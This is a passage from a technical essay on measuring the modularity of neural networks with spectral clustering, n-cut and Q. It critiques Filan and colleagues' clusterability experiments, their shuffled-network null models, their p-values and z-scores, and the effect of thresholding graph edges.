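As with the highest Q, nobody expects an efficient exact method for finding the lowest n-cut. Shi and Malik include Christos Papadimitriou's proof that the problem is NP-complete even for graphs laid out as grids. Spectral clustering solves an easier problem instead and converts the answer into a partition.

For two clusters, one can write a partition as a list $y$ with one number per node: a positive value for every node in one cluster and a negative value for every node in the other. With suitable values (they depend on the two volumes), the n-cut equals

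$$\frac{y^T L\, y}{y^T D\, y} = \frac{\sum_{\text{edges}} A_{ij}(y_i - y_j)^2}{\sum_i d_i\, y_i^2}.$$

$D$ is the diagonal matrix of node degrees, and $L = D - A$ is the graph Laplacian. The numerator is small when strongly connected nodes have similar entries in $y$. If $y$ may contain only two values, minimising the fraction is as hard as the original problem. But if the entries can be any real numbers, with one condition that stops them all from being equal, the best $y$ is an eigenvector of the normalised Laplacian $L_{\text{norm}} = D^{-1}L$. Standard software can compute this eigenvector quickly.

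The version for $k$ clusters has four steps:

1. Compute the degrees and form $L_{\text{norm}}$.
2. Find its first $k$ eigenvectors, meaning those with the smallest eigenvalues. Each has one entry per neuron.
3. Use the $k$ entries of each neuron as its coordinates, which places every neuron at a point in $k$-dimensional space.
4. Group the points with k-means. This algorithm starts from $k$ centres, assigns each point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until the groups settle.

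In the eight-neuron graph, the first eigenvector has the same entry for every neuron and eigenvalue 0, as it does in any graph. The second is +1 on group I and −1 on group II, so all of group I lands on one point and all of group II on another, and k-means separates them easily. The second eigenvalue is $2e/(1+e)$, or 0.182 at $e = 0.1$, which equals the n-cut of the partition. In general, the second eigenvalue is at most the lowest two-way n-cut, because the easier problem allows every two-valued $y$ and many others.

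The method is exact when the graph consists of $k$ disconnected parts. Von Luxburg shows that $L_{\text{norm}}$ then has one zero eigenvalue per part, and all the nodes of a part land on the same point. Dense networks are far from that case, and the partition can be much worse than the best one. Her example is the "cockroach graph", a ladder with some rungs missing. On a cockroach graph of 400 nodes, a closely related algorithm that measures the size of each part by node count instead of volume cuts 100 edges, although cutting two would divide the graph just as evenly.

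She concludes that there is no guarantee at all on the quality of the result. *Lecture Notes on Spectral Graph Methods* (2016) recommends her tutorial but warns that some of its claims about such guarantees are wrong. Bounds do exist, but they are loose. One that Shi and Malik cite relates the second eigenvalue to the best two-way cut, here the one that severs the smallest share of the smaller side's volume. If the eigenvalue is 0.182, that share lies somewhere between 9 and 60 per cent. (In the eight-neuron graph it is 9.)

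Shi and Malik found the later eigenvectors unreliable because approximation errors build up. Instead of using many eigenvectors at once, they preferred to split the graph in two, then split each part again with a fresh calculation. They also ignored eigenvectors whose entries varied smoothly from node to node. The entries of such an eigenvector have no natural gap, so many different cuts have nearly the same n-cut and the choice among them is arbitrary. Filan and colleagues use all twelve eigenvectors together, without such a filter.

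The arbitrariness appears even in the eight-neuron graph when it is split into three clusters. The first two eigenvalues are 0 and 0.182, and the next four are all exactly 1. The third eigenvector can therefore be any mixture of four different patterns, and the mixture the software returns depends on arbitrary numerical details.

K-means adds some variation of its own because its result depends on where the centres start. Researchers usually run it from several random starts and keep the tightest grouping. Filan and colleagues used ten starts for most networks, but 100 for large image classifiers trained on the ImageNet photo collection, where the clusters were less stable. An earlier version of their paper, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), reports that when they randomly shuffled the weights of certain unpruned networks, the n-cuts of the shuffled copies tended to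 form two separate peaks. They had no explanation for this, but the algorithm may have been finding two different kinds of partition.

### What counts as a low n-cut

A published n-cut of 8.9 means little without knowing what a network with no clusters would score. Suppose someone divides an evenly weighted graph at random into $k$ clusters of equal volume. On average, a share $1 - 1/k$ of each cluster's edge weight then leads out, and the $k$ shares add up to

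$$\text{n-cut} = k - 1.$$

For twelve clusters the reference value is 11. The clusters don't need to have equal volumes, since under the null model of Q the expected shares add up to $k - 1$ for any sizes.

Filan and colleagues measured untrained networks with $k = 12$. Their MLPs scored between 10.2 and 10.4, small convolutional networks between 10.90 and 10.95, and VGG networks, a deeper convolutional design, between 8.45 and 8.63. Because all the weights were still random, training can't explain why the VGGs scored between 1.5 and 2 points below the MLPs.

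Depth probably explains the differences in n-cut between these networks. As with Q, cutting a layered network between layers severs little weight. If an algorithm makes such cuts first and then divides each slab of layers at random, the expected n-cut is $k$ minus the sum, over the slabs, of the share of each slab's volume that stays inside it. If all the weights in the MLPs were the same size, one cut between the first and second hidden layers would give shares of 0.86 and 0.80, and an n-cut of 10.34. The small convolutional networks have only three layers in the graph, so cutting between layers doesn't lower the n-cut and the prediction stays at 11. The VGGs have thirteen convolutional layers. If the twelve sets of connections between them had equal total weight, cutting into six slabs would lower the n-cut to 8.5. All three predictions are close to the measured values. This arithmetic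 doesn't establish where the algorithm actually cut, but it suggests that n-cuts of networks with different depths shouldn't be compared directly, and that a fair baseline for these MLPs is about 10.3.

After training on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and pruning 90 per cent of their weights, the MLPs scored 8.88 on average. With dropout, a training method that switches off random neurons at each step, they scored 8.35. Part of the drop from 10.3 comes from the pruning itself, since a sparse graph is easier to divide. Dividing the scores by 12 gives the probability that an edge drawn from a randomly chosen cluster leads out of it, which is 74 per cent without dropout and 70 per cent with it. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular*, despite its title, calls the trained networks "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

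### Small detached groups

Shi and Malik designed n-cut so that splitting off a few nodes wouldn't give a low score. This works for a single node, because all its edges lead out, but fails for a small group whose few edges stay inside it, like the added pair in the ten-neuron graph.

Filan and colleagues encountered this with L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights during training. Some of these networks had an n-cut near zero, apparently because the partitions were extremely unbalanced, with small groups of neurons almost disconnected from the rest. If eleven pairs of neurons were detached from the rest of a 1,818-neuron network, the algorithm would return those pairs and everything else as its twelve clusters. The n-cut would be about zero even if the remaining 1,796 neurons had no structure.

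When an L2 network's n-cut was near zero, the researchers retrained the network until its n-cut was well above zero. They felt that the near-zero values didn't reflect the bulk of the network, which is reasonable, but the L2 results therefore describe a selected set of networks. The pruned L2 networks had an average n-cut of 8.34 on MNIST, almost the same as the dropout networks, but this average excludes the lowest scores.

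The selection also catches only the extreme cases. A single detached pair takup one of the twelve clusters and adds almost nothing to the sum, so an evenly weighted network with one such pair would score about 10 instead of 11. That difference is nearly twice the one dropout made on MNIST. A network with one or two detached groups would have looked unusually clusterable, but its n-cut would have been too far from zero for the selection to catch it.

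The paper describes this retraining only for the trained networks, not for the shuffled copies used for comparison. Some of those copies also had very low n-cuts. For pruned MLPs trained on MNIST with L1 regularisation, which penalises the absolute size of weights, the copies averaged 2.72, while the trained networks averaged 10.06. Detached groups are a likely reason. It would have been cleaner to remove such groups from every graph before scoring it, as the researchers already did with neurons that had no connections.

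### The number of clusters

The 2020 version of the paper used four clusters, partly to save computing time, and the later version used twelve. To check whether the choice mattered, the researchers also clustered pruned MLPs with other values of $k$. They trained ten networks with dropout and ten without on each of two datasets, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), and compared every network with 320 shuffled copies of itself. With two clusters, none of the 40 networks had a lower n-cut than all of its copies, but 37 did with four clusters, all 40 with seven, and 39 with ten.

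The MNIST averages show what was different about two clusters. The third column gives the prediction for an evenly weighted network that is cut once by depth and otherwise divided at random.

| $k$ | $k - 1$ | One depth cut | Pruned, no dropout | Pruned, dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.34 | 0.333 | 0.332 |
| 4 | 3 | 2.34 | 2.000 | 1.840 |
| 7 | 6 | 5.34 | 4.556 | 4.222 |
| 10 | 9 | 8.34 | 7.137 | 6.688 |
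| 12 | 11 | 10.34 | 8.880 | 8.350 |

At $k = 2$, the cut between early and late layers alone accounts for almost the entire score. The Fashion-MNIST networks were similar, with averages of 0.319 and 0.312. With only two clusters to make, the algorithm probably separates early layers from late ones. Shuffling the weights within each matrix doesn't change the matrix's total weight, so a cut between layers has exactly the same n-cut in the trained network and in every shuffled copy. With four or more clusters, the algorithm must also divide neurons within layers, where the arrangement of the weights affects the n-cut.

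This too is an inference, and one result doesn't fit it well. The 2020 version included MLPs trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. At $k = 2$, nine of the ten networks trained without dropout beat all their copies, as did nine of the ten trained with it. The margins were small (an average of 0.306 against 0.313 without dropout), but a pure depth cut would have produced no margin. At $k = 4$, only one of the ten networks trained without dropout passed the same test. The 2021 paper omits these networks and conjectures that the findings hold for any number of clusters that is neither too small nor close to the number of neurons.

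Shi and Malik avoided choosing $k$ by setting a limit on n-cut and splitting the graph until the next split would exceed it. They used a limit of 0.04 for a photograph of a baseball game. The MLPs' two-way n-cuts were about eight times higher than that, so the same rule would not have split any of them. A limit tuned for photographs may not suit neural networks, though, and choosing the limit is no less arbitrary than choosing $k$.

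### Attempts at a scale-free measure

A scale-free measure would allow comparisons between partitions with different numbers of clusters. *Identification of Natural Modularity*, an essay from a 2022 training programme for AI safety researchers, tries to build one from n-cut. Its example is a graph of 52 playing cards, with an edge between any two that share a suit or a rank. Each card has 12 edges within its suit and three within its rank.

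| Division of the pack | $k$ | n-cut | n-cut / $k$ | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two suits in each half | 2 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.37 |
| Four suits | 4 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| Thirteen ranks | 13 | 10.4 | 0.80 | 0.12 |

(The essay's figure of 0.2 for the four suits is the value per cluster.) The suits are the natural division, but n-cut is lower for the halves. A commenter on the essay suggests dividing n-cut by $k$, which gives the probability of leaving a random cluster. This makes the numbers easier to interpret, but it still favours fewer clusters, and the undivided pack still scores 0. Q is highest for the suits, although in larger graphs its resolution limit means that maximising it can merge natural clusters.

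The essay proposes to call $k$ a natural number of clusters if exactly one partition into $k$ clusters has the lowest n-cut. Two fails this test, because there are three equally good ways to pair up the suits. Four passes. Thirteen fails, although the essay claims that it passes with the ranks as the unique best partition. Keeping three suits whole and splitting the fourth into one group of four cards and nine single cards also gives thirteen clusters, with the same n-cut as the ranks, 10.4.

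The essay acknowledges that weighted graphs are a more serious obstacle. When edge weights are arbitrary real numbers, two partitions almost never have the same n-cut, so nearly every $k$ has a unique best partition and would count as natural. The definition would need to treat nearly equal scores as ties, and to distinguish ties between similar partitions from ties between very different ones. The essay leaves open how to do either.

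## Comparing a network with shuffled versions of itself

A network's n-cut depends on whether the network has clusters, but also on the number of clusters, the network's depth, the share of weights that are zero and the spread of the nonzero weights. Filan and colleagues therefore compared each trained network with random networks that share some of these properties. If the trained network has a clearly lower n-cut, the shared properties can't explain the difference.

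### What each null model holds fixed

They used three kinds of random network, and each rules out different explanations.

| Null model | What stays the same | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | The number of layers and neurons | The sizes of the weights, how many are zero, and where they sit |
| All weights shuffled within each layer | The architecture and the full set of weights in each matrix, including zeros | Which two neurons each weight connects |
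| Only non-zero weights shuffled | All of the above, and which connections exist | Which of the existing connections gets which weight |

An untrained network is a weak comparison for a pruned one. Deleting 90 per cent of the weights makes a graph easier to cut into clusters, so a pruned network can score as more modular than an untrained one even if training created no modular structure.

The full shuffle deals with this by randomly reordering all the numbers in a weight matrix (65,536 of them between two hidden layers of 256 neurons). The copy has the same number of zeros, the same large weights and the same total as the original, so depth alone gives the trained network no advantage. Relative clusterability is how much lower the network's n-cut is than the n-cuts of such copies.

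The third null model is stricter for pruned networks, because pruning determines which connections survive. If a network has a lower n-cut than its full shuffles but not than the copies with the same connections, the pattern of surviving connections explains the low n-cut, and the sizes of the weights don't lower it further. Filan and colleagues computed both n-cut distributions for pruned MLPs trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

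The pruned MNIST networks with dropout show why the choice of null model matters. Untrained MLPs of this shape scored about 10.3 and the trained networks scored 8.35, a drop of 1.95. Fully shuffled copies of the trained networks averaged 9.25, so about 1.05 of the drop comes from the distribution of weight values, mainly because most of the weights are zero, and only 0.90 comes from how training arranged them.

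Neither shuffle preserves the degree of each neuron. A trained network may have a few neurons with very strong connections and many that hardly matter, and shuffling evens out these differences. The null model behind Q preserves the degrees, so "more clustered than chance" means something different for the two scores.

### From a gap to a p-value

To judge whether a gap could be luck, one makes many shuffled copies, clusters each of them and looks at the spread of their n-cuts. The z-score expresses the gap in units of that spread:

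$$z = \frac{\text{n-cut of the network} - \text{mean n-cut of the copies}}{\text{standard deviation of the copies}}.$$

A z-score of −3 means that the network's n-cut lies three standard deviations below the average copy.

The one-sided p-value is the probability that a random shuffle would do at least as well as the network. With $N$ copies, of which $b$ have an n-cut as low as the network's or lower, the usual estimate is

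$$p = \frac{b + 1}{N + 1}.$$

The added 1 counts the network itself as one of the possible arrangements. With 50 copies, the lowest possible value is 1/51, or about 0.02, however far the network lies below them. The researchers made 320 copies of some pruned MLPs, which lowers the minimum to 1/321, or about 0.003.

This floor matters less when several networks pass the same test. At ten clusters, 39 of 40 pruned MLPs each had a lower n-cut than all 320 of their shuffled copies. If the weights were arranged at random, only about one network in 321 would pass, so chance is not a plausible explanation for 39.

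A z-score can give a smaller p-value than counting copies, but this assumes that the n-cuts of the copies follow a bell curve, which they may not. Counting is safer when they don't. Suppose half the copies of a network have n-cuts close to 9 and half close to 10, so that the mean is 9.5 and the standard deviation about 0.5. A network with an n-cut of 8.8 would have a lower n-cut than every copy, but its z-score would be only −1.4, which corresponds to a p-value of 0.08 on a bell curve.

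A low p-value also doesn't mean that the clusters are well separated. The eight-neuron graph's weight matrix has 16 entries, eight equal to 1 and eight equal to $e$, which can be arranged in 12,870 ways. In 18 of these arrangements, the neurons fall into two equal groups with every weight of 1 inside a group, as in the original. Those 18 have the lowest two-way n-cut for any $e$ between 0 and 1, so the exact p-value is 18/12,870, or 0.0014, even when $e$ is close to 1 and the groups are barely separated.

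| $e$ | Lowest two-way n-cut | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.182 | 0.0014 |
| 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.0014 |
| 0.99 | 0.995 | 0.0014 |

At $e = 0.99$ the network is almost uniform. Half of its edge weight crosses between the groups, and the n-cut is within half a per cent of the value for a network with no groups. The p-value is still as low as it is at $e = 0.1$, because it depends only on how rare the arrangement is among the shuffles. Researchers have to separately report the effect size, which is how far the n-cut falls.

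### What the 2021 experiments found

Filan and colleagues ran these comparisons on MLPs, small convolutional networks and VGGs, all of which are small by current standards. They trained each kind with and without pruning, and also tested several larger networks trained on ImageNet. Four of the results, all for twelve clusters, show how much the outcome can vary. The last two columns give the n-cut divided by 12, which is the share of edges that lead out of a typical cluster.

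| Network | n-cut, trained | n-cut, shuffled | Difference | Edges leaving, trained | Edges leaving, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruned MLP, MNIST, dropout | 8.35 | 9.25 | −9.7% | 70% | 77% |
| Small pruned convolutional network | 10.46 | 10.03 | +4.3% | 87% | 84% |
| Pruned MLP, MNIST, L1 regularisation | 10.06 | 2.72 | +270% | 84% | 23% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 4.125 | 4.185 | −1.4% | 34.4% | 34.9% |

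The MLPs trained with dropout show the clearest effect. Training arranged their weights so that clusters have noticeably fewer outgoing edges than they would by chance, although 70 per cent of the edges from a typical cluster still lead outside it.

The small pruned convolutional networks, by contrast, were less clusterable than their own shuffled copies, even though their n-cut of 10.46 is below the score of about 10.9 for an untrained network of the same design. The shuffled copies show that the set of weights left after training and pruning is easy to cut, and that the trained arrangement makes it harder. Comparing the networks only with untrained ones would therefore give the false impression that training had made them more modular.

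The comparison with shuffles matters even more for the VGGs trained on CIFAR-10. An untrained VGG already has an n-cut of about 8.5, so a raw n-cut of 8 after training would be weak evidence of clusters.

In April 2021, a reviewer who signs as Zach judged the results mixed in Rohin Shah's Alignment Newsletter, a weekly digest of AI safety research. He thought the evidence was strong for pruned networks but uneven for convolutional ones, and noted that few people prune their networks in practice. He also suspected some circularity, since one could almost define pruning in terms of clusterability.

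One of the paper's authors replied that a sparse graph need not be clusterable. Expander graphs, for example, have few edges, but every sizeable group of nodes has many edges leading out. He conceded that these graphs aren't wired like neural networks. His stronger argument was that the pruned networks were more clusterable than shuffled copies with the same number of zeros, so sparsity alone can't account for their scores. This rebuts the charge of circularity for the MLPs, but the small convolutional networks are a counterexample to any general claim that pruned networks are more clusterable than their shuffled copies.

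In his doctoral thesis, *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, Filan (2024) concludes that trained networks are "typically" more clusterable than untrained ones, and "often" more clusterable than random networks with the same distribution of weights.

### Does the structure come from the data?

If relative clusterability reflects a division of labour, it should depend on whether the task can be divided into parts. Filan and colleagues tested this in several ways.

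They trained MLPs on images of pure noise with random labels, so the networks could only memorise which image had which label. When the networks couldn't do this, they weren't notably more clusterable than their shuffled copies. After the researchers made memorising feasible, the networks that succeeded were about as clusterable as those trained on MNIST.

The networks in the failed runs were trained and pruned too, so those steps alone don't create the clusters. The network also has to learn something. But in the successful runs, networks that memorised random labels scored as well as networks that recognise digits, even though random labels have no sub-tasks, at least none that a person would recognise. So a good relative clusterability score on MNIST doesn't show that the network has split digit recognition into parts.

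Filan and colleagues suspected that clusters form when a network can compute different features of the input in parallel, with no communication between the computations. For another set of experiments, they built "halves" datasets, in which each image contains two smaller images side by side. The two smaller images showed different things in one version and the same thing in a control version. For convolutional networks, which apply the same kernels everywhere in an image, they used "stack" datasets instead, with the two images in separate input channels.

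The newsletter reported that the paired images had increased modularity. The author who replied thought this overstated the result. On the halves datasets, networks that saw different images were more clusterable relative to their shuffles, but their raw n-cuts were no lower than those of the controls. Their advantage on the relative measure must therefore come from the shuffled copies, whose n-cuts were either higher or less variable. On the stack datasets, networks that saw different images did somewhat better on both measures.

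This is weak support, given that the experiment's task is almost two separate tasks. However, an MLP doesn't have to keep the halves apart, because every hidden neuron can receive input from both, and the network must combine the two at some point to give one answer.

A third experiment contradicted the hypothesis that data made of unlike parts yields more clusterable networks. The researchers mixed MNIST with LINES, a set of pictures of lines. In one version, every class contained both lines and digits. In the other, classes 0 to 4 contained only lines and classes 5 to 9 only digits, so a network could in principle handle them with separate groups of neurons. They trained five networks on each dataset, with and without dropout. The n-cuts did not show the expected difference. One possible reason is that digits are also made of strokes, so a neuron that detects lines is useful for both kinds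 of picture and separating them would have little benefit.

### When the shuffled copies are easier to cut

The pruned MLPs with L1 regularisation have the strangest result in the table. Taken at face value, it means that training made these networks far less modular than chance.

The 2.72 for the shuffled copies is odd. Small detached groups can explain it only if shuffling creates them, which it plausibly does. L1 regularisation pushes most weights close to zero and leaves a few large ones. In a trained network, the large weights have to form paths from input to output, because a strong connection into a neuron is useless if no strong connection leads out of it. They therefore tend to meet at the same neurons and form one connected core. Shuffling scatters them, so some connect two neurons that have no other strong connection, and each such pair is nearly detached from the rest of the graph.

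A rough calculation shows how quickly this happens. Suppose each weight matrix has 256 strong weights and the rest are negligible. Two hidden neurons form a detached pair if their only strong connections are to each other. A trained network could put all the strong weights between two hidden layers on 16 neurons in each layer, since 16 × 16 = 256, and there would be no detached pairs. Shuffling each matrix gives every hidden neuron, on average, one strong connection from the layer before and one to the layer after. Two strongly connected hidden neurons would then have four other strong connections between them on average, so the chance that they have none is about $e^{-4}$, or 1.8 per cent. With 256 strong connections in each matrix, that gives about 4.7 detached pairs per matrix between hidden layers, and 14 across the three such matrices.

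The shuffled copies in this example have more than eleven pairs, enough to bring a twelve-way n-cut close to zero, while the trained network has none. The average of 2.72 for the real copies suggests that many of them had something similar, but Filan and colleagues would have to list the clusters in those copies to confirm it.

If this is right, we can learn little from the comparison about whether the L1 networks have modules. It mainly shows that a trained network concentrates its strong weights on certain neurons and a shuffled one doesn't. A milder form of this effect may explain why the small pruned convolutional networks scored worse than their shuffled copies. Shuffling only the non-zero weights wouldn't remove the effect, because the large weights would still be scattered among many tiny ones. A better null model for such networks would rearrange the weights while keeping every neuron's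 degree, as the null model of Q does.

The bias can also hide real clusters, especially in networks with a few dominant weights. A network with two clear groups of neurons, each with its own core of strong weights, could still score worse than shuffled copies that contain many detached pairs.

### ResNet-50 and the size of the gap

ResNet-50, a residual network for classifying photographs, has the opposite problem. It scored 4.125, while its shuffled copies averaged 4.185 with a standard deviation of 0.001, which gives a z-score of about −60. Even allowing for rounding in the standard deviation, ResNet-50 is at least 40 standard deviations below the shuffled mean, too far to be explained by chance.

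But the gap is 0.06, or 1.4 per cent, so the trained network is practically as hard to divide into clusters as its shuffled copies. Out of every 200 edges drawn from randomly chosen clusters, about 69 leave their cluster in the trained network and about 70 in a shuffled one.

The z-score is so large because the shuffled copies have nearly identical modularity scores. ResNet-50 has around 25 million weights, and when a shuffle redistributes them, the random differences largely cancel out. The spread of a sum relative to its size generally shrinks with the square root of the number of independent terms, so a network with 100 times as many weights would have roughly a tenth of the relative spread. The same percentage gap would then give a z-score ten times larger. Z-scores therefore can't be used to rank networks of different sizes by modularity.

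The standard deviation of 0.001 also measures only the variation among the shuffles. Training ResNet-50 again from a different random start could easily change its n-cut by more than that, and a single trained network isn't enough to tell whether the gap of 0.06 would remain.

Shah raised a related doubt in the newsletter. ResNet-50 had one of the best raw scores in the paper, but a larger model also offers more chances to find a good cut, so he asked what the right default for comparison was. He also noted that the clustering algorithm had been less stable on the ImageNet networks. The author replied that relative clusterability provides the default. Large convolutional networks other than ResNets were more clusterable than their shuffled versions, but by no more than most small networks were, so the author attributed their low raw scores to their depth, which lets an algorithm "cluster"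 by layer. He said the ResNets were much more clusterable relative to their shuffled versions than ordinary networks were, so architecture couldn't fully explain their scores.

Architecture accounts for nearly all of ResNet-50's low n-cut. A graph with no clusters and no layers would score 11. ResNet-50 scores 6.875 below that and its shuffled copies score 6.815 below it, so less than 1 per cent of the difference depends on where training put the weights. The ResNets may well stand out by z-score, but ResNet-50's n-cut is only 0.06 below that of its shuffled copies, compared with 0.90 for the pruned MNIST networks.

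Other readers had trouble telling whether these differences were large, and one asked whether a fall in n-cut from about 11 to 8 meant anything. With twelve clusters, the share of edges that lead out of a typical cluster falls from 92 to 67 per cent. That change is substantial, but someone who studied one of these clusters alone would still miss two thirds of its connections.

### Single layers and language models

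All the networks in the 2021 paper classified images or fitted simple functions. Shah asked at the time whether modularity would become more pronounced in larger models with more realistic data. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, come closest to an answer for transformers. They adapted the spectral method to one weight matrix at a time, treating the neurons on either side as the two layers of the graph. Because each graph covers only one matrix, the method can no longer divide the network by depth.

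Their score, which they call clusterability, is an inside share with squared weights:

$$C = \frac{\sum_{\text{inside}} W_{ij}^2}{\sum_{\text{all}} W_{ij}^2}.$$

Golechha and colleagues clustered layers by their weights, treated as links between neurons, and by their gradients, the adjustments that training makes to each weight. The gradient method assumes that weights which change together belong to the same circuit, and it gave somewhat better clusters. For a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, dividing a layer into two clusters gave a $C$ of 0.6, and $C$ fell as the number of clusters grew. They report similar results for Pythia-70m, a small language model, and describe the clusters as highly enmeshed.

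Squaring the weights makes a layer look more divided than taking their absolute values does, because it gives large weights more influence. In the eight-neuron graph at $e = 0.5$, the inside share $f$ is 0.667, but $C$ is 0.8. If a layer with two equal groups has a $C$ of 0.6, its $f$ is about 0.55.

They compare 0.6 with 0.5, the value for two equal clusters drawn at random ($1/k$ in general). That is a lower bar than a shuffled layer, because a clustering algorithm finds the best division it can, and even a random matrix has some divisions that are better than average. For a square matrix of random weights that follow a bell curve, a rough calculation gives

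$$C \approx 0.5 + \frac{0.9}{\sqrt{n}}$$

for the two clusters that spectral clustering would find, where $n$ is the number of neurons on each side. With 256 neurons this is 0.56, and with about 80 it reaches 0.6, the value for the trained layer. In a wide language-model layer the search gains less. The MLP matrices of Pythia-70m join 512 numbers to 2,048 neurons, and the same calculation gives about 0.53. Trained weights often include more extreme values than a bell curve, which would raise these figures.

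The search alone could therefore account for some or all of the gap between 0.5 and 0.6. Measuring shuffled copies of the same layers would show how much. The result could only strengthen the researchers' conclusion that ordinary training leaves the clusters badly entangled, because the gap above a proper baseline would be smaller than 0.1.

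## Density and the choice of threshold

Shuffled copies have the same density as the original network, but researchers often change that density before computing any score. In an unpruned network, nearly every possible edge is present, and most of the edges are weak. Deleting all edges below a threshold can reveal groups that the weak edges obscure, but it also raises the score of networks that have no groups.

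Suppose a layer joins 256 neurons to 256 others, and both sides divide into the same two equal groups. Within each group, one connection in twenty has weight 1, and every other connection in the layer has weight 0.1. All 1,638 strong connections lie within groups, but the 63,898 weak ones have almost four times as much total weight. The inside share is therefore 0.59 and Q is 0.09, so the layer looks almost undivided. Deleting the weak connections raises the inside share to 1 and Q to 0.5.

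Now shuffle the weights of this layer, so that the strong connections no longer follow any groups. A clustering algorithm will still find a split that does better than chance. For a random layer with $n$ neurons on each side, the best split into two that spectral clustering would find has roughly

$$Q \approx 0.64 \times \frac{\text{standard deviation of the edge weights}}{\text{mean edge weight}} \times \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

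This gives about 0.05 before the deletion and 0.25 after it. The scores of the real layer and the shuffled one both rose by a factor of 5.4. The weak edges were all identical, so they contained neither information about the groups nor noise, and deleting them only reduced the total by which the score is divided. The groups therefore look much clearer after the deletion, although the evidence for them has not changed.

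### What random graphs score

In an Erdős–Rényi graph, the simplest kind of random graph, every pair of nodes has the same probability $p$ of being connected, so $p$ is also the expected density. Such a graph has no groups, but Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral showed in *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks* (2004) that its best partition has a Q far above zero.

One of their examples has 200 nodes and $p = 0.02$, which gives about 400 edges, or four per node. If we divide the nodes into seven equal groups at random, each group contains about eight edges. But there are so many possible divisions into seven groups that at least one typically has about 36 edges in each group. About 250 of the 400 edges then lie inside groups, and Q is about 0.49, in the middle of the range that Newman and Girvan reported for real networks with clear clusters.

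Reichardt and Bornholdt, in *When are networks truly modular?*, derived a formula for this accidental score. They showed that finding the partition with the highest Q is equivalent to finding the lowest-energy state of a spin glass, a type of disordered magnet. Physicists had already worked out how few edges one must cut to divide a random graph into equal parts. From those results they obtained

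$$Q \approx 0.97\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{pN}},$$

where $N$ is the number of nodes and $pN$ is the average degree. For 1,000 nodes the formula gives:

| Density | Average degree | Highest Q of a random graph |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 500 | 0.03 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.09 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.31 |

Deleting 98 per cent of the edges of a random graph that has half of all possible edges raises its Q tenfold. The Q that a random graph gets by chance depends mainly on its average degree, so it is lower for a larger graph at the same density. With 10,000 nodes and a density of 0.01, the formula gives 0.10. Reichardt and Bornholdt checked the formula by maximising Q on random graphs of 10,000 nodes. They also found that dense random graphs split into a few clusters and sparse ones into many, so the number of clusters isn't evidence of structure either.

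Guimerà and colleagues estimated that the accidental Q falls in proportion to the average degree to the power of −2/3, while the formula above has a power of −1/2. McDiarmid and Skerman (2018), in *Modularity of Erdős-Rényi random graphs*, proved that −1/2 is correct. For large graphs that have an average degree of at least one and aren't nearly complete, the highest Q almost certainly lies between two fixed multiples of $1/\sqrt{pN}$. The proof doesn't determine the exact multiples, so the figure of 0.97 still depends on the physics argument and the simulations. For average degrees up to about one, Q approaches 1 because the graph consists of many small pieces that can each be a cluster.

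The two estimates hardly differ for sparse graphs. For 1,000 nodes with an average degree of 10, the formula of Guimerà and colleagues gives 0.32. But at an average degree of 100 it gives 0.07, which is about a quarter too low for a threshold.

McDiarmid and Skerman propose, as a minimum standard, calling a partition significant only if its Q is higher than that of a typical random graph with the same density. Newman and Girvan's 64-node test graph meets this standard by only about 0.18. Its planted groups gave a Q of 0.5, and a random graph of that size and density would score about 0.32.

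Accidental Q also depends on how evenly edges are spread across nodes. According to *Partitioning and modularity of graphs with arbitrary degree distribution*, it is proportional to the average of the square roots of the degrees divided by the average degree. If half the nodes have four edges and half have 36, this ratio is 0.20, compared with 0.22 if every node has 20. A random graph with the same density but equal degrees would therefore give a baseline slightly too high for this network.

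These formulas apply to graphs where any two nodes can be connected, which isn't true of a layered neural network. For a single layer with 256 neurons on each side, the calculation for two clusters gives about 0.04 at density 0.5, 0.12 at density 0.1 and 0.40 at density 0.01. In a deeper network, cuts between layers raise the score further. Researchers therefore need to measure the score that arises by chance on shuffled copies of the network, but the formulas explain why it will be high after they delete most of the edges.

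### Ways to thin a graph

The simplest method is an absolute threshold, which deletes every edge weaker than a fixed value, but the same value can be strict for one part of a network and lenient for another. ReLU networks are commonly initialised by drawing each layer's weights from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sqrt{2/n}$, where $n$ is the number of incoming connections per neuron. In the MNIST networks of Filan and colleagues, the first hidden layer has 784 incoming connections per neuron and the later ones have 256. With this initialisation, a threshold of 0.15 would keep 0.3 per cent of the weights in the first matrix and 9 per cent in the next. The input pixels would then look largely separate from the rest of the network in the clustering, only because the threshold had removed most of their connections. Training changes the weights, but nothing makes their typical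 size equal across layers.

Neuroscientists have studied the effect of thresholds more than AI researchers have. They build graphs whose nodes are brain regions or sensors and whose edges measure how closely two nodes' signals vary together, and then usually apply a threshold. Garrison, Scheinost and colleagues (2015), in *The (in)stability of functional brain network measures across thresholds*, report that published studies had used correlation thresholds from 0.1 to 0.8. They scanned 100 people at rest, divided each brain into 278 regions and computed network measures at every threshold from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01.

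The measures were unstable across absolute thresholds. For example, path length, the average number of edges on the shortest route between two nodes, was longer in women at some thresholds and longer in men at others. The researchers tested each threshold separately at the 5 per cent level, so some isolated differences may be due to chance. But a study that used one threshold or a narrow range could have confidently reported either result.

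A proportional threshold keeps a fixed share of the strongest edges, such as the top 10 per cent, so every network has the same density. Garrison and colleagues found their measures more stable under this rule. But it keeps the same number of edges whether or not that many are meaningful. In an untrained layer, for instance, the top 10 per cent are all noise. Van Wijk, Stam and Daffertshofer (2010), in *Comparing Brain Networks of Different Size and Connectivity Density Using Graph Theory*, point out that the rule keeps edges that are noise in a weakly connected network and discards real connections in a strongly connected one.

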